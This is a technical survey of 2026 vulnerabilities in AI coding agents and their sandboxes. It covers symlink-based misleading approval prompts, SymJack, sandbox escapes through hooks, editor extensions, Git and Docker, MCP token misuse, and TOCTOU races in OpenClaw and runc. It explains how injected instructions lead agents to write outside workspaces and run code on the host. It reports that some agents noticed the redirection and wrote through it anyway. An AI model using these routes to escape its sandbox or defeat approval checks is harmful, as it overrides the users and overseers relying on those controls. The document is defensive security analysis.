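Wiz separates two faults, each with its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration. In one, the software follows a link out of the workspace, and in the other, the user interface misrepresents information the user needs for a decision. Antigravity, Cursor and Claude Code had both faults. The prompt showed the link rather than its target, and when the user agreed, the software wrote to the target.

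Either fault can occur without the other. Augment followed the link but had no approval prompt. A product can also follow links safely if it tells the user where they lead. This is useful because some developers link several projects to one shared settings file, and an agent that refused every link would get in their way. Cognition chose to refuse links anyway, at least for the editing tools, while Claude Code's current versions follow the link and show a warning. Refusal protects users who don't read prompts, whereas a warning has to be accurate because the user relies on it to decide.

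The public vulnerability records for Amazon Q and Cursor cover the problems with links and paths but not what the user saw. A vendor could therefore fix the recorded flaw and still have a prompt that misdescribes another action.

In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the timing was also wrong. Windsurf's Accept and Reject buttons looked like a request for permission, but the attacker's key was already in the file when they appeared, so even an accurate display would not have prevented the write. Wiz calls this kind of confirmation an undo mechanism because the user can only reverse a change that has already happened.

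Writing first and reviewing later is reasonable for ordinary code, because the file is part of the project and the developer can usually recover the old version. It works badly for a file of login keys, because other programs on the machine act on that file as soon as it changes. An attacker who logged in before the user clicked Reject could install a second way in that would still work after the key was removed. The user also has to notice that something is wrong, which the file name on the screen does not indicate.

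The Next Web's *One symlink trick breaks 6 top AI coding agents, from Amazon* judged that Claude Code "handled it worst", because its prompt hid what it had recognised in its own reasoning. That seems harsh, since Claude Code at least waited for an answer. A suspicious user could have inspected the file and refused, a chance that users of Amazon Q, Augment and Windsurf did not have.

Since 23 October 2026, Windsurf's successor has applied agents' edits directly to files by default, with the in-editor review areas switched off. Users could have mistaken those areas for a permission check. Protection against links now depends on the editing tools refusing to write through them, which is better than relying on review buttons that appeared after the file had been written.

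### What the agents noticed

In three of the products, Wiz found signs that the model had recognised the real target. Amazon Q's agent identified the link in its reasoning and wrote through it anyway. In one Claude Code test, the model reasoned that the supposed settings file was "actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a common shell). In another, it identified the file as a symbolic link to Claude's own settings. The approval prompt still showed only the file's harmless name.

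Wiz also attributes the zsh remark, in identical words, to Augment's agent. In Augment's case the remark appeared in the chat, where the user could have read it, but the agent then changed the file without asking. Wiz doesn't explain why the same sentence appears for two products.

Wiz's summary is "The agent knew. The user didn't." The fault was in the software around the model, though the summary is easy to misread as a claim that the model concealed something. In products like these, ordinary software usually builds the prompt from the file name in the model's tool call. The call contained the link's name, so the user saw that name, whatever the model had written in its reasoning.

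Showing the model's reasoning in the prompt would be a weak fix. An attacker who can influence what a model does may also be able to influence how it explains its actions. The model may also miss the link, as another of Wiz's tests on Augment suggests. Wiz placed a link in the project that pointed to fake cloud credentials stored elsewhere, then asked the agent about keys in the project. The agent read the outside file, repeated its contents in the chat and treated it as part of the project, replying, "Yes, this project has a hardcoded AWS key!" The file system can supply the real location whether or not the model notices the link.

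These episodes are only modest evidence about whether models cross boundaries on their own. Nobody told the agents to escape, but the attacker's instructions in the repository directed them to the link, and no earlier refusal had marked the target as forbidden. A model may also recognise a shell's configuration file without recognising that it lies outside the permitted area. The cases in which the model identified the link itself are stronger evidence, because they show that an agent can see the redirection and carry on. Wiz reports individual examples but not how often this happened over repeated runs.

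### What the user had agreed to

Wiz reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic rejected the report the next day as outside its threat model. Anthropic argued that the user in Wiz's scenario had consented twice, first by confirming that they trusted the folder, which Claude Code asks users to do before a session begins there, and then by approving the edit. In Anthropic's view, a user who trusted a folder was responsible if it contained a malicious link.

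A practical argument for this view is that developers routinely run build scripts and tests from repositories they trust, and a malicious script can change files across the machine without exploiting links. A product that tried to protect users from everything in a folder they said they trusted would have to treat much of normal programming as an attack.

Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt shows a project file while the edit will change the list of login keys, the user's agreement is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz seems to have the better argument about the prompt itself. Trusting a folder cannot mean approving every later edit, or the product would have no reason to ask about individual edits. In this case, the user agreed to change a file in the folder, but the software changed one outside it.

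Users approve nearly all the prompts they see, so even accurate prompts would often fail to stop a harmful write. But an inaccurate prompt gives even a careful user no reliable way to catch one. Some products have also kept approvals valid after the approved content changed, so it is not enough for a prompt to be accurate when the user clicks.

AWS and Anthropic differ on which flaws the vendor is responsible for. The other flaw in AWS's bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, let a malicious workspace run commands automatically, but only after the user had agreed to trust that workspace. AWS still treated it as a defect in its own product and fixed it.

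Wiz accepts that Anthropic's position is coherent and says it has no definitive answer to what it calls a question of design philosophy. It adds that "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but by its own count only three of the six had released fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* also presents the matter as a design question that the industry has not settled.

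Anthropic's and Wiz's accounts of Claude Code also conflict. On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic told Wiz that version 2.1.32 had already added a warning about symbolic links after an internal review. That version came out on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz's table of affected products lists version 2.1.42, which, judging by its number, should be a later release and should have included the warning.

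The warning may not have covered the kind of link that Wiz used, or Wiz may have listed a different version from the one in its screenshots. Anthropic's reply of 15 February, as Wiz quotes it, relied on the user's consent and did not mention a warning. Wiz says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn the user, but does not say when this change was introduced. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* reports Anthropic's claim that its mitigations came first, but does not describe a test of the versions. The published accounts do not establish which explanation, if either, is correct.

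### The same argument about shell commands

Six weeks before Wiz published, the security company Adversa AI described a related attack that went through the shell. In *SymJack*, Utevsky (2026) tested the attack on seven command-line agents, and it worked on all of them: Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, xAI's Grok Build, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini and newer Antigravity.

The user saw a request to copy what appeared to be a video file from one project folder to another. The destination was a link to the agent's configuration, so the copy replaced the agent's settings. The next time the agent started, it launched a program chosen by the attacker, with the user's full rights and outside any sandbox.

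The built-in editing tools in these products check for sensitive files, but a shell command bypassed those checks. The permission layer checked the command's text without resolving the copy's destination. GitHub's agent warned about links that pointed outside the project, but the warning didn't show the resolved target, so the user could not tell which file would change.

None of the companies had accepted the report as a new vulnerability when Utevsky published:

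- Anthropic ruled it out of scope. Its reward programme excludes the use of symbolic links and aliased commands to get around permission prompts, and it again held that a user who trusts a folder takes responsibility for the contents.
- Google described the attack as something users do to themselves, since they download the repository and approve the command.
- OpenAI closed the report as a false positive. It called the attack theoretical and pointed out that the user approves the copy.
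- Cursor declined it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links.
- xAI and GitHub had not replied.

Google's two decisions are hard to reconcile. It fixed Antigravity's misleading prompt for file edits on 22 May, but by 26 May it had declined a report about misleading prompts in its command-line tools. One possible distinction is that a shell prompt shows the exact command, so the product has not written a false description of its own. But Watson's work on system call wrappers had already shown the limits of this defence. A user who reads the whole copy command still doesn't learn which file it will overwrite.

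SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* argues that this is "not a bug within the coding agents", which simply follow instructions, and that users could stop the attack by refusing the copy. That may be fair to the model, but it is less fair to the product, whose permission layer exists to help users judge such requests. The article also says that users see nothing to worry about.

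Anthropic rejected the report, but Utevsky compared Claude Code versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129 and found that the later version had new warnings when a copy would reach Claude's configuration. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about version 2.1.32, which concerned the prompt for the built-in editing tools. The comparison also doesn't show that the report caused the change, though Utevsky implies that it did.

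The improvement was also less complete than Utevsky's summary suggests. According to the summary, Claude Code now shows the real destination, but in one case in the detailed comparison the warning still showed the link's path. In another, involving private login keys, the main question included no warning, and the sensitive folder appeared only in a secondary option to allow access permanently. Utevsky therefore calls the patch partial. A week later, Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced another prompt for users of a mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. It appears before Claude Code writes files that can run code.

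Companies also run coding agents on automated build machines, which test each proposed change to a project and often hold passwords and signing keys. Agents there commonly trust the workspace and approve their own tool calls so that work doesn't wait for a person, and better prompts cannot help when nobody reads them. Utevsky warns that on such a machine a single malicious contribution could trigger the whole attack without anyone clicking anything. The argument that the user consented is weak there, because the owner approved the automation in advance and never saw the copy.

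## Trusted programs that acted on what a sandboxed agent had written

CVE-2026-39861, a flaw in Claude Code that became public in April 2026, allowed a write outside the workspace without any prompt, whereas the misleading approval prompts had given the user a chance to refuse. Of the recent cases, it most closely resembles Hardy's compiler, because it required two programs with different authority, neither of which could have done the damage alone.

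### One program made the link and another followed it

The first program, a shell command inside the sandbox, could create and change files in the workspace, but the operating system blocked it from writing anywhere else. Before version 2.1.64, it could also create symbolic links that pointed outside the workspace. Creating such a link did not violate the write restriction, because it left the target file unchanged.

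The second program was the Claude Code application, which ran outside the sandbox with the user's rights. It was restricted only by its own rules, under which it was supposed to ask before writing outside the workspace. When it later wrote to a path that passed through the link, it wrote to the link's target without asking. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), neither program could write outside the workspace on its own, but "their combination could write to arbitrary locations", which could let an attacker run code outside the sandbox.

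So the application used its own permission to reach a destination that the sandboxed command had chosen. Claude Code received a name inside the workspace after the sandboxed command had changed what that name referred to, whereas Hardy's compiler received the billing file's real name.

The two programs were also restricted differently. The command could not write outside the sandbox, while the application could but did not have the user's agreement to do so. The bug could therefore be fixed either by stopping the command from creating such links or by making the application resolve the name before it writes. The Janus team's experience suggests that the second fix is more reliable, because a ban on creating links does not affect links that already exist.

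An attacker still had to get the model to read text that would lead it to run the command. CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but rated its technical impact as total. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* credits the report to the HackerOne user philts. Anthropic's automatic updates delivered the fix to most users.

### Seven findings from Pillar Security

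In that case the deputy was the agent's own application, but many other programs on a developer's machine could also be deputies. Code editors have extensions that inspect each project, version-control tools run helper programs, and background services listen for requests. Most of these read files from the project folder, where a sandboxed agent is allowed to write.

Pillar Security, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, spent several months looking for such programs around four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) summarised seven findings. In most of them, the agent wrote only where it was allowed to, and a program outside the sandbox later ran what the agent had written or treated it as trusted settings.

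| Program outside the sandbox | Product | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python extension | Cursor | It ran a program file that the agent could replace | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Hook engine | Cursor | It ran commands from settings the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Task runner | Antigravity | It ran a task the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
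| Git extension | Cursor | It acted on Git settings that the sandbox rules missed | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Git | Codex CLI | A command on the "safe" list could do more than read | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Docker Desktop | Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | It carried out requests the agent could not carry out itself | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a vulnerability |
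| Features of macOS | Antigravity | The sandbox's rules left them within reach | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

Pillar prompted every escape in its published demonstrations with explicit instructions to the agent, because those are the easiest to reproduce. The researchers point out that an attacker could hide the same instructions in a project's documentation.

### Editor extensions and hooks

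Python developers usually give each project a virtual environment, a folder with its own Python program and add-on packages. Cursor includes Microsoft's Python extension, which looks for these environments and runs the Python program in each one to identify it. The extension did this outside the sandbox. On macOS, a sandboxed agent could replace that program, and the extension would run the replacement with the user's full rights.

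Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), a copy of the official record from August, gives the severity as 7.7. Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* proposes either turning off the automatic search or preventing the sandbox from changing a virtual environment's files. The second option would be awkward for an agent that has to install packages, which normally means changing those files.

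The file in this case was in the workspace, and the agent was allowed to change it. Canonicalization would have returned the correct location and the permission layer would have allowed the write, so the failure did not come from a missing path check.

The hook flaw, CVE-2026-48124, arose from Cursor's support for hook settings in Claude Code's format, which lets teams use both products on one project. Before version 3.0.0, an agent could write such a settings file in the workspace, and Cursor would run the commands in it when the agent finished its turn. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), those commands ran "without dedicated user approval" and could keep running in later turns. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5.

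Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, blames what he calls the compatibility trap. A team protects its own product's settings folder, then adds support for a competitor's format and thinks of it as routine integration work. The competitor's files can also start programs, but the rules that protect sensitive settings don't cover them because they have a different name.

Cohen suggests asking the user before any hook from the workspace runs, with a prompt that names the command and the file it came from. He prefers a stronger fix, which is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's own commands. This would remove the deputy's extra authority, so it would matter much less who had written the file, but it would also break hooks that need access to something outside the workspace.

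Pillar found a similar problem in Antigravity's task runner. The agent wrote a task definition for the editor, and the host later ran it even though Antigravity was in Secure Mode. Google classed this finding and the one about Antigravity's macOS sandbox as valid vulnerabilities, but lowered their severity because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July that Google had not patched either.

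Google has a point that an attack with more preconditions is less urgent. But this precondition is easily met, because coding agents routinely read strangers' code.

### Version-control metadata

Several products had problems with Git, the version-control program that most software projects use. Git keeps its records and settings in a folder inside the project, and some settings name programs for Git to run automatically. An agent that can change these settings can therefore make Git run a program of the agent's choice the next time anybody uses the project.

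Cursor had already fixed one flaw of this kind in version 2.5. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how, in earlier versions, an agent under an attacker's influence could write to poorly protected Git settings and get code to run outside the sandbox without any action by the user. Pillar then found that Git could also use metadata stored under a different name, which Cursor's path rules did not cover. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

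Canonicalization would not have caught the second flaw, because the unusual name was already the file's real name. The file was dangerous because of how Git would use it, which a checker can't determine from the path alone. The checker also needs rules that match how Git finds its settings, and developers have to update those rules as Git changes.

Claude Code had a similar flaw in how it handled worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same Git repository. It let a worktree take the name that Git normally uses for its metadata folder, and it let the agent move to worktrees outside the sandbox. An attacker could combine these behaviors with links to overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026). The attack required the user to clone a malicious repository and start Claude Code on it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607*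 (2026) lists 2.1.163 as the fixed version.

The mistake in Codex CLI was in its permission layer, which kept a list of commands it could run without asking. One Git command was on the list because its name suggested that it only displays information, but it could do more depending on its arguments and the project's settings. The list would have been reasonable for a tool whose commands always do one thing. With Git, a rule that approves a command by its first two words also approves anything the rest of the line can make it do. OpenAI fixed the bug in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity issue.

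A flaw in Cursor's command-line agent let commands run without the agent's involvement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reported in August that a cloned repository could run commands through the worktree feature before the user had said whether they trusted the repository. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched it on. Manifold Security found the problem and reported it to Cursor on 20 July. Within three days, Cursor changed what happened before the trust question. It then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact, and published no advisory.

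### A local service and three answers

Docker Desktop, a program for running containers on a personal computer, includes a background service that has wide access to the machine and takes requests from other programs. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports the same finding for Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three sandboxes started by forbidding everything except what the agent needed, but each could be configured to let the agent reach this service, which ran outside the sandbox.

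The three vendors gave different answers:

- Cursor agreed that the agent should not reach Docker from inside the sandbox and released a fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) gives the fixed version as 3.0.0 and the severity as 7.7. Before the fix, the agent could get access to the user's home folder and run commands with the user's rights.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was not intended and paid for the report, but marked it as informational and declined to request a CVE. It argued that Codex blocks such services by default, so the user must have allowed access.
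- The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explains the risk.

OpenAI's argument has some merit. A user who deliberately connects an agent to a powerful service has given it some of that service's power, so the sandbox has not broken a guarantee. But the argument is weaker when the user didn't understand what they were allowing. In Lisichkin's Codex test, the user had turned on network access. Many users would take that as permission to download a package, without realising that it could also let the agent reach a service on their own machine. Cursor treated its own flaw as a high-severity vulnerability, even though it also required the user to turn on network access.

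Some coverage made the repairs sound more complete than they were. The table in Cohen and colleagues' overview marks the Docker finding as fixed for all three products, but links only to Cursor's advisory. The Next Web wrote that three vendors had patched their products and that Google had not patched its two Antigravity findings. By its count, the four products come from three vendors, including Google, so only two vendors fixed anything in the series.

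### Settings for the next session

Three months before Pillar's series, Cymulate described a related group of flaws in which the trusted program was the agent's own product, which acted on what the agent had written the next time the product started. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber called these flaws configuration-based sandbox escapes in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*.

The agent's settings control whether the sandbox is on, which actions need approval and which commands run automatically. The product reads some of these settings from the project folder at startup, before it has set up a sandbox for the session. If sandboxed code can write those settings, it can't do much with them immediately, but it can leave them for a later session, which will read them with the user's authority.

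The clearest example was CVE-2026-25725, which affected Claude Code on Linux. The sandbox made the project's settings file read-only if the file existed when the session started, even if it was empty, but most projects didn't have one. In those projects, code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook to it, and Claude Code would run the hook on the host the next time the user opened the project.

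Protecting a file that doesn't exist is hard because this kind of sandbox usually makes a file read-only by mounting the existing file as read-only. Cymulate recommended either creating an empty placeholder or making the whole settings folder read-only. Anthropic received the report on 5 January 2026, released a fix on 21 January and later paid a bounty.

Google acknowledged Cymulate's report on Gemini CLI in January but had neither fixed the problems nor announced a decision by 7 April, when Cymulate published. OpenAI closed the report on Codex CLI as informational after eight days, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings in question needed the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues disputed the second reason and received no answer before the case closed in March.

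The second reason would settle the matter if it were correct, but only a test of the version concerned could show whether it is. The first is hard to accept because a sandbox is there for when the model has been misled or has made a mistake. Rejecting a report because it begins with a misled model excludes the main situation the sandbox was built for. Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-39861 even though its record for that flaw also lists prompt injection as the way in.

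The flaws Cymulate reported have the same cause as Pillar's, but the delay between the agent writing something and a trusted program acting on it is longer. Cursor's hook ran when the agent finished its turn, perhaps seconds after the agent wrote it. Settings for the next session could wait for days, until the user had forgotten what the first session was about. An investigator would then find that a new session had started a program from the project's own settings, and would need an earlier log to find out who wrote them.

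### Tool servers and other people's tokens

A deputy can also be a remote service, such as an MCP server that has permission to use someone's email or source code and acts on an agent's requests. The MCP documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did, for one particular problem with such servers.

It concerns OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing a password. The service issues a token, a piece of data that proves the permission. Suppose an MCP server connects many AI applications to a calendar service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make the server dangerous:

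- The server uses one fixed identity with the calendar service, whichever application is asking.
- New applications can register with the server automatically.
- The calendar service remembers, with a cookie in the user's browser, that the user has agreed.
- The server doesn't ask the user about each new application itself.

A user connects a legitimate application and agrees to share their calendar. Later, an attacker registers their own application and persuades the user to click a link. The calendar service recognises the server's identity and the cookie, so it does not ask for consent again. The attacker's application can then access the calendar as that user.

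The user had agreed to one application, but the calendar service recorded an agreement with the server behind that application. The protocol therefore requires the server to keep its own list of the applications each user has approved, and to ask the user to approve any new one before it contacts the outside service. The request must name the application, list the permissions it wants and show where the tokens will go. The protocol's designers have since deprecated this form of automatic registration, but the attack still works against servers that support it without these checks.

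A separate rule forbids token passthrough, in which a server receives a token from an application and forwards it to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for that server. A server that needs to call another service must obtain a different token from that service's authorization system.

A server that forwards the user's token acts with the user's authority instead of its own, as Hardy's compiler should have done, but the token carries no information about the particular request. It gives general access to an account, and whoever holds it can usually use it. If a server accepts tokens meant for other services, an attacker who has stolen one of them can use it there too. The service at the end of the chain may also assume that the server has checked a token it only passed along. That service's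 logs may then show the wrong party, and limits on how often each application can make requests may stop working.

Separate tokens fix those problems, but the server keeps its own authority, so it still has to work out which user each request is for. The protocol's advice on handles covers one case. A handle is an identifier that the server gives out for something like a shopping cart or a long-running job, and the agent sends it back with each request. The server must not treat possession of the handle as proof of identity, and should check that it belongs to the user making the request.

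With Hardy's capabilities, holding a reference counts as permission, but this works only when the operating system keeps references where programs can't forge or freely copy them. An MCP handle is ordinary text in a tool call, so someone may guess it or find it in a log.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's software development kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026), written for the Agentic AI Foundation, said the new version turns the lessons of past confused-deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements", but these apply only to those who use the protocol's authorization rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and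 advises servers that communicate with an application through the local machine's standard input and output not to follow those rules.

Many of the servers that read and change files for coding agents are local ones like these. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the application that starts them. It advises developers to sandbox them with as few privileges as possible, but a server without a sandbox still complies with the protocol.

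The token rules also don't detect when a model has been misled. A hidden instruction on a web page could lead an agent to delete a calendar entry even when the user has approved the application and the server holds the right token. Every check would pass, because the checks establish which program sent the request and on whose account, but not whether the user wanted the entry deleted.

### Whether the agents broke the sandbox

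The Next Web's headline described the researchers as having escaped the sandboxes "without ever breaking them", which is mostly right about the mechanism. In the Python and hook cases, the operating system enforced every limit on the agent's own process, and the researchers didn't need a kernel bug. A stricter sandbox around the same process would not have helped as long as the agent could still write the files.

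Cohen and colleagues were more careful and wrote "in almost every case". Their exception is the macOS sandbox in Antigravity, whose rules allowed the agent to do anything not on a list of dangerous operations. The fault there was in the sandbox's own rules, so it makes little sense to describe that sandbox as intact.

Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported that Pillar considers these flaws a trust problem rather than classic sandbox escapes. Yet Cohen argues that the hook flaw is a sandbox escape, because the boundary is supposed to control which commands run on the machine and the hook's command ran without that control. The titles of CVE-2026-39861, CVE-2026-73217 and CVE-2026-73218 also use "sandbox escape".

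The severity scores for CVE-2026-39861 are inconsistent about whether the harm extended beyond the vulnerable system. Under CVSS 4.0 it scores 7.7, with no harm listed outside that system. Under CVSS 3.1 it scores 10.0, which is possible only if the scorer decides that the damage reached something under a different security authority.

The second view is more useful to users. People turn on a sandbox to keep an agent's mistakes inside the project folder. They have no reason to care which process changed their login settings, and it would be accurate but unhelpful to tell them that the sandbox worked as designed. A vendor that advertises the sandbox as protection for the machine has to treat the programs that read the agent's files as part of the design.

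Pillar goes further and argues that an agent was never sandboxed if it can write what other systems will read later. By that standard hardly any coding agent could be sandboxed, since its job is to write code for other programs to run. A developer who decides to run the code has at least had the chance to read it, whereas an editor extension runs it because a file has appeared. But developers often run a project's tests without reading all of the dozens of files an agent has changed, and those tests run outside the sandbox with the developer's own rights.

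## State that changed between the check and the use

In a time-of-check bug, the software checks the right object and reaches the right answer, but the object changes before the software acts. In most of Pillar Security's cases, by contrast, the file stayed as the agent had left it until a trusted program read it. The time between the check and the action can be far less than a second when a program opens a file. It lasts several seconds when an agent waits for its model to choose the next step, and it can last for months when a user's approval never expires.

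### Swapped files in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can read files, send mail and run tools in response to chat messages. Its plugins and remote integrations are supposed to run in a sandbox with less access. *Escaping the Agent* (February 2026), from the security company Snyk, describes a race condition in the code meant to keep sandboxed sessions inside their workspace.

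Before a session used a file, OpenClaw checked each part of the path for symbolic links. Helper functions on the host then opened the file by name, following any links. Code in the sandbox could replace an ordinary file with a link after the check but before a helper opened it. The session could then read or overwrite files elsewhere on the host, even if the user had made the workspace read-only or had given the session no access to it. The check also reported success as soon as it reached a part of the path that did not exist.

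Code inside the container can't detect when the check happens, so an attacker has to guess the timing. Snyk found that about a quarter of attempts succeeded. A program can retry immediately after a failure, so the failed attempts do little to stop an attack.

An agent can trigger an ordinary link bug without noticing, but a race like this involves repeated swaps around a file request, which are much harder to explain as an accident. A log that showed them would suggest that the model, or someone else's code in the sandbox, was trying to get out.

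Snyk argues that adding more checks cannot fix the flaw, because each new check also leaves a gap before the use. The sound method is to open the folders along the path one at a time and keep each one open, so that nobody can redirect the path afterwards. Node.js, which OpenClaw runs on, does not expose the system call this requires. The researchers therefore moved the file operations into the sandbox's container, where a swapped link can lead only to something the container could already reach.

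### A second race with a similar description

CVE-2026-44112, made public in April, sounds almost identical. According to the official record, VulnCheck's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026), an attacker could swap in a symlink to redirect a write outside the permitted folder.

The CVE and Snyk's race are almost certainly separate flaws, although none of the records explicitly distinguishes them. The CVE concerns writes through OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use, while Snyk's race was in the path check behind OpenClaw's general file tools. The CVE record also credits a different reporter, Vladimir Tokarev. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), the finders' own account, dates the report to April, more than a month after Snyk's article came out.

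The fixes also differ. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026) describes the fix for writes in version 2026.4.22. OpenShell now works out the real destination, refuses to write through unsafe links, and uses write functions that cannot leave the permitted folder. The same version fixed CVE-2026-44113, the matching race in reads. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenShell FS bridge reads pin and verify the opened file* (2026), OpenShell now opens the file and verifies what it opened before returning the contents.

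Under CVSS 3.1, GitHub Advisory Database gives the write race a severity score of 5.3, while VulnCheck gives it 9.6. GitHub assumes the attack is difficult and damages only the integrity of OpenClaw itself. VulnCheck assumes it is easy, reaches other systems, and can also stop them working. GitHub is more convincing on difficulty, since CVSS 4.0 treats having to win a race as a condition of the attack and only GitHub's 4.0 score includes such a condition. But the write lands outside the sandbox, so VulnCheck's assessment of the harm is more convincing.

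Cyera, which sells data-security software, reported that one search engine showed about 65,000 public OpenClaw servers and another showed 180,000. Both counts include servers whose owners had already updated. An attacker also first had to run code inside the sandbox, for instance through a malicious plugin or an injected instruction. CISA listed no known exploitation of the write race and judged that attackers could not automate it.

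OpenClaw's maintainers had been publishing similar advisories since early March:

- GitLab Advisory Database's *Sandbox media TOCTOU could read files outside sandbox root* (2026) concerns media files, whose paths OpenClaw validated first and read later by a separate route. It may overlap with Snyk's finding, which also affected images.
- GitLab Advisory Database's *Sandbox staged writes could escape the verified parent directory before commit* (2026) concerns temporary files. OpenClaw validated the final destination, but had not secured the folder where it first put the data.
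- GitHub Advisory Database (2026) lists CVE-2026-32977, a race in the last step of a write, which version 2026.3.11 fixed.
- GitHub Advisory Database's *Sandbox escape via TOCTOU race in remote FS bridge readFile* (2026) covers CVE-2026-41296, a race in reading files through the connection to a remote sandbox.

By the end of March the project had defences that worked on open files instead of file names, but not every function used them. GitHub Advisory Database's *Sandbox file operations use check-then-act, bypassing fd-based TOCTOU defenses* describes how the operations for removing files and creating folders still checked a name and then acted on it. The maintainers thought the original report exaggerated the problem, but they accepted this part of it and fixed the operations in version 2026.3.31.

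The maintainers were fixing one function at a time, but every function that accepted a path needed the same fix. Garfinkel's team ran into a similar problem with Janus, where restricting one operation left another available that had the same effect.

### Three ways out of a container

Moving file operations into a container, as Snyk did for OpenClaw, makes the container's boundary more important. Docker and many other products use runc to start containers. In November 2025, Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, announced fixes for three runc flaws that could let an attacker break out of the container completely (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025). Sarai had also done much of the earlier research on this kind of bug.

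All three involve special files through which the Linux kernel exposes its settings. Some of these files control the whole machine, so runc stops containers from writing to them. But runc has to set up the container before handing over control, and it does so with more authority than the container will have. If an attacker can change what a name refers to during setup, runc uses that authority on the wrong file.

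| Flaw | What runc relied on | What runc then did | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | An empty device file inside the container | Laid it over sensitive kernel files to hide them | Replace the device with a link, so that runc made a kernel file writable |
| CVE-2025-52565 | A terminal device inside the container | Attached it as the container's console | Replace the device with a link, with the same result |
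| CVE-2025-52881 | A check that the destination was a genuine kernel file | Wrote security labels and settings to it | Redirect the write to a different genuine kernel file |

A simpler variant of CVE-2025-31133 needed no link. If the attacker deleted the empty device, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files uncovered, another case of failing open that could disclose information from them.

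CVE-2025-52881 came from the fix for a 2019 attack in which runc wrote a container's security labels to a fake file, so the labels never took effect. The maintainers had runc confirm that the destination was a real kernel file, but runc still didn't check that it was the intended one. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) describes this fix as incomplete. The maintainers knew about the weakness and had discussed it at conferences as future work, but other researchers reported it before a fuller fix was ready.

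The flaws were also worse in combination. The default rules of Linux's optional security modules, which can limit what a container does, could block attacks that used either device flaw, but CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker prevent those rules from applying. Giving the container its own administrator account with no administrator rights on the host was a more dependable protection, because the kernel then refuses the container's writes to the sensitive files.

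An agent could not exploit these flaws just by running commands in a container that had already started. Each attack requires someone to start a container with unusual settings for attaching files and folders, and Sarai notes that people who run only images from trusted sources were not exposed. Build files, which specify how to make container images, can also include such settings. Coding agents often write them, so a service outside the sandbox that builds whatever an agent has written would have been at greater risk.

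The repair took more than 20 patches, which the maintainers released in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. They reworked the library that looks up paths and reviewed every place where runc writes to a file. The safer lookups can fail even when there is no attack. The kernel stops a lookup if someone renames a folder or mounts a file system at the wrong moment, which also happens during normal use of a busy machine. The first version of the patch tried 32 times before reporting a possible attack. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3%, based on a test that renamed folders as fast as a 16-core laptop could. With more retries, no failure appeared in over 50,000 runs.

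Sarai called the mistakes "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and warned other projects. The developers of two similar programs, youki and crun, were preparing patches. The LXC project appeared to have comparable bugs, but it does not count these escapes as security flaws because it considers any container that shares the host's administrator account insecure. This policy resembles the coding-agent vendors' arguments about threat models, though LXC at least tells users which configuration to avoid.

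### The pause while the model thinks

While an agent's model generates the next step, somebody can change what the agent has just read. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a set of test tasks for studying this problem.

Lilienthal and Hong began with AgentDojo, an existing test suite of 97 tasks that agents do in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed only a single tool call, because a check and a later use require at least two. That left 66 tasks.

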